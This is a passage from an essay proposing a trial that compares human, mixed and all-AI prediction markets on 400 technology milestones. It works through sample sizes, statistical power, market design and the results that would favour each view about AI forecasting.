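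If 3.9% of its questions are on technology, the system would have to write about 16,500 to get 640 technology questions. That share could be much higher if the system started from engineering schedules and regulators' filings instead of general news. But more questions on the same few events add little, and a question with a two-year deadline can still take two years to resolve.

Backtests avoid the wait for questions to resolve. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a system that poses questions as of a past date and lets AI agents search an archive. Backtests are useful for choosing agents, but people can't take part on equal terms because they remember what happened.

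### A trial that could decide between the views

A trial with 400 milestones would be large enough. Each would have deadlines 6, 12, 18 and 24 months away, making 1,600 deadline contracts. If the score gaps on one milestone's four deadlines have a correlation of 0.5, the contracts provide about as much information as 640 independent ones. The operator would compare three markets in pairs, and making three comparisons raises the risk of a false result. *evalci* (2026) describes software that applies a standard correction for this. At the correction's strictest step, each comparison needs about 590 independent contracts, only slightly fewer than the 640 available.

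The milestones would open in four batches of 100, six months apart, so that a jump in AI ability would reach each batch at a different stage. At most a fifth would concern AI, and the rest would come from fields such as energy, medicine, space and computer chips. People would check the rulings on when each milestone arrived. Bosse and colleagues spent an average of 13 minutes per question on human checks, so checking all 400 milestones might take about 90 hours.

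The operator would recruit 600 people and randomly assign 400 to a human market and 200 to a mixed one. The mixed market would also have 200 AI agents, and an all-AI market would have 400. Each market would then have 400 traders, which makes the comparison fairer than in Nagar and Malone's football experiment, where the numbers were unequal. The agents would use models from several companies, since copies of the same model repeat each other's errors.

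All three markets would use Hanson's logarithmic rule with the same settings, starting prices and total play money. Traders would have a separate budget for each milestone. Cash prizes for accuracy would help keep people trading, as they did on SciCast. The main score would use prices taken at a fixed hour two weeks after each batch opens.

Comparing market prices with two simpler forecasts would show whether trading improves accuracy. One is the average of the probabilities that the AI agents state before they trade. The other is a rule, written in advance, based on how often similar milestones have met their deadlines.

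| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Trust human markets | The human market beats the AI market by about 0.02 or more, and adding AI traders doesn't improve it |
| Hand the work to AI traders | The AI market is at most 0.02 worse than the human market, or the mixed market beats the human one |
| Let AI forecasters replace the market | The agents' average forecast is at most 0.02 worse than the best market |
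| Doubt both | No market beats the simple rule, or the markets' lead over it disappears at 24 months |

More than one of these results could occur together. For example, if the AI market and the average of the agents' forecasts both match the human market's accuracy, AI agents can forecast as well as the human market without trading.

Failing to find a difference wouldn't be enough to show that AI is as good. With 640 independent contracts, the 95% margin of error is about 0.012, so the whole interval could fit within 0.02 of zero. With the 64 questions in the AIA Forecaster's live test, the margin would be about 0.037 under the same assumptions, and a small human lead could easily go unnoticed. Surprises that affect several contracts at once could also make the trial less precise than planned. If they halved the effective number of independent contracts, the trial could reliably detect only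 differences of about 0.027 or more.

A test of judgment alone doesn't account for AI's lower cost. The operator could add a second all-AI market that spends as much on agents as the human market spends on recruitment and prizes. This would test Buterin's proposal more directly, but the added comparisons would require more milestones.

The last of the 24-month contracts would settle three and a half years after the trial began. The sceptics' main argument is about longer waits, so each ladder should also include deadlines five and ten years away. Traders would have less reason to price these carefully, because any prize for accuracy would be years off. But recording the prices would cost almost nothing, and in the late 2030s researchers could use them to compare how well humans and AIs forecast dates ten years ahead.
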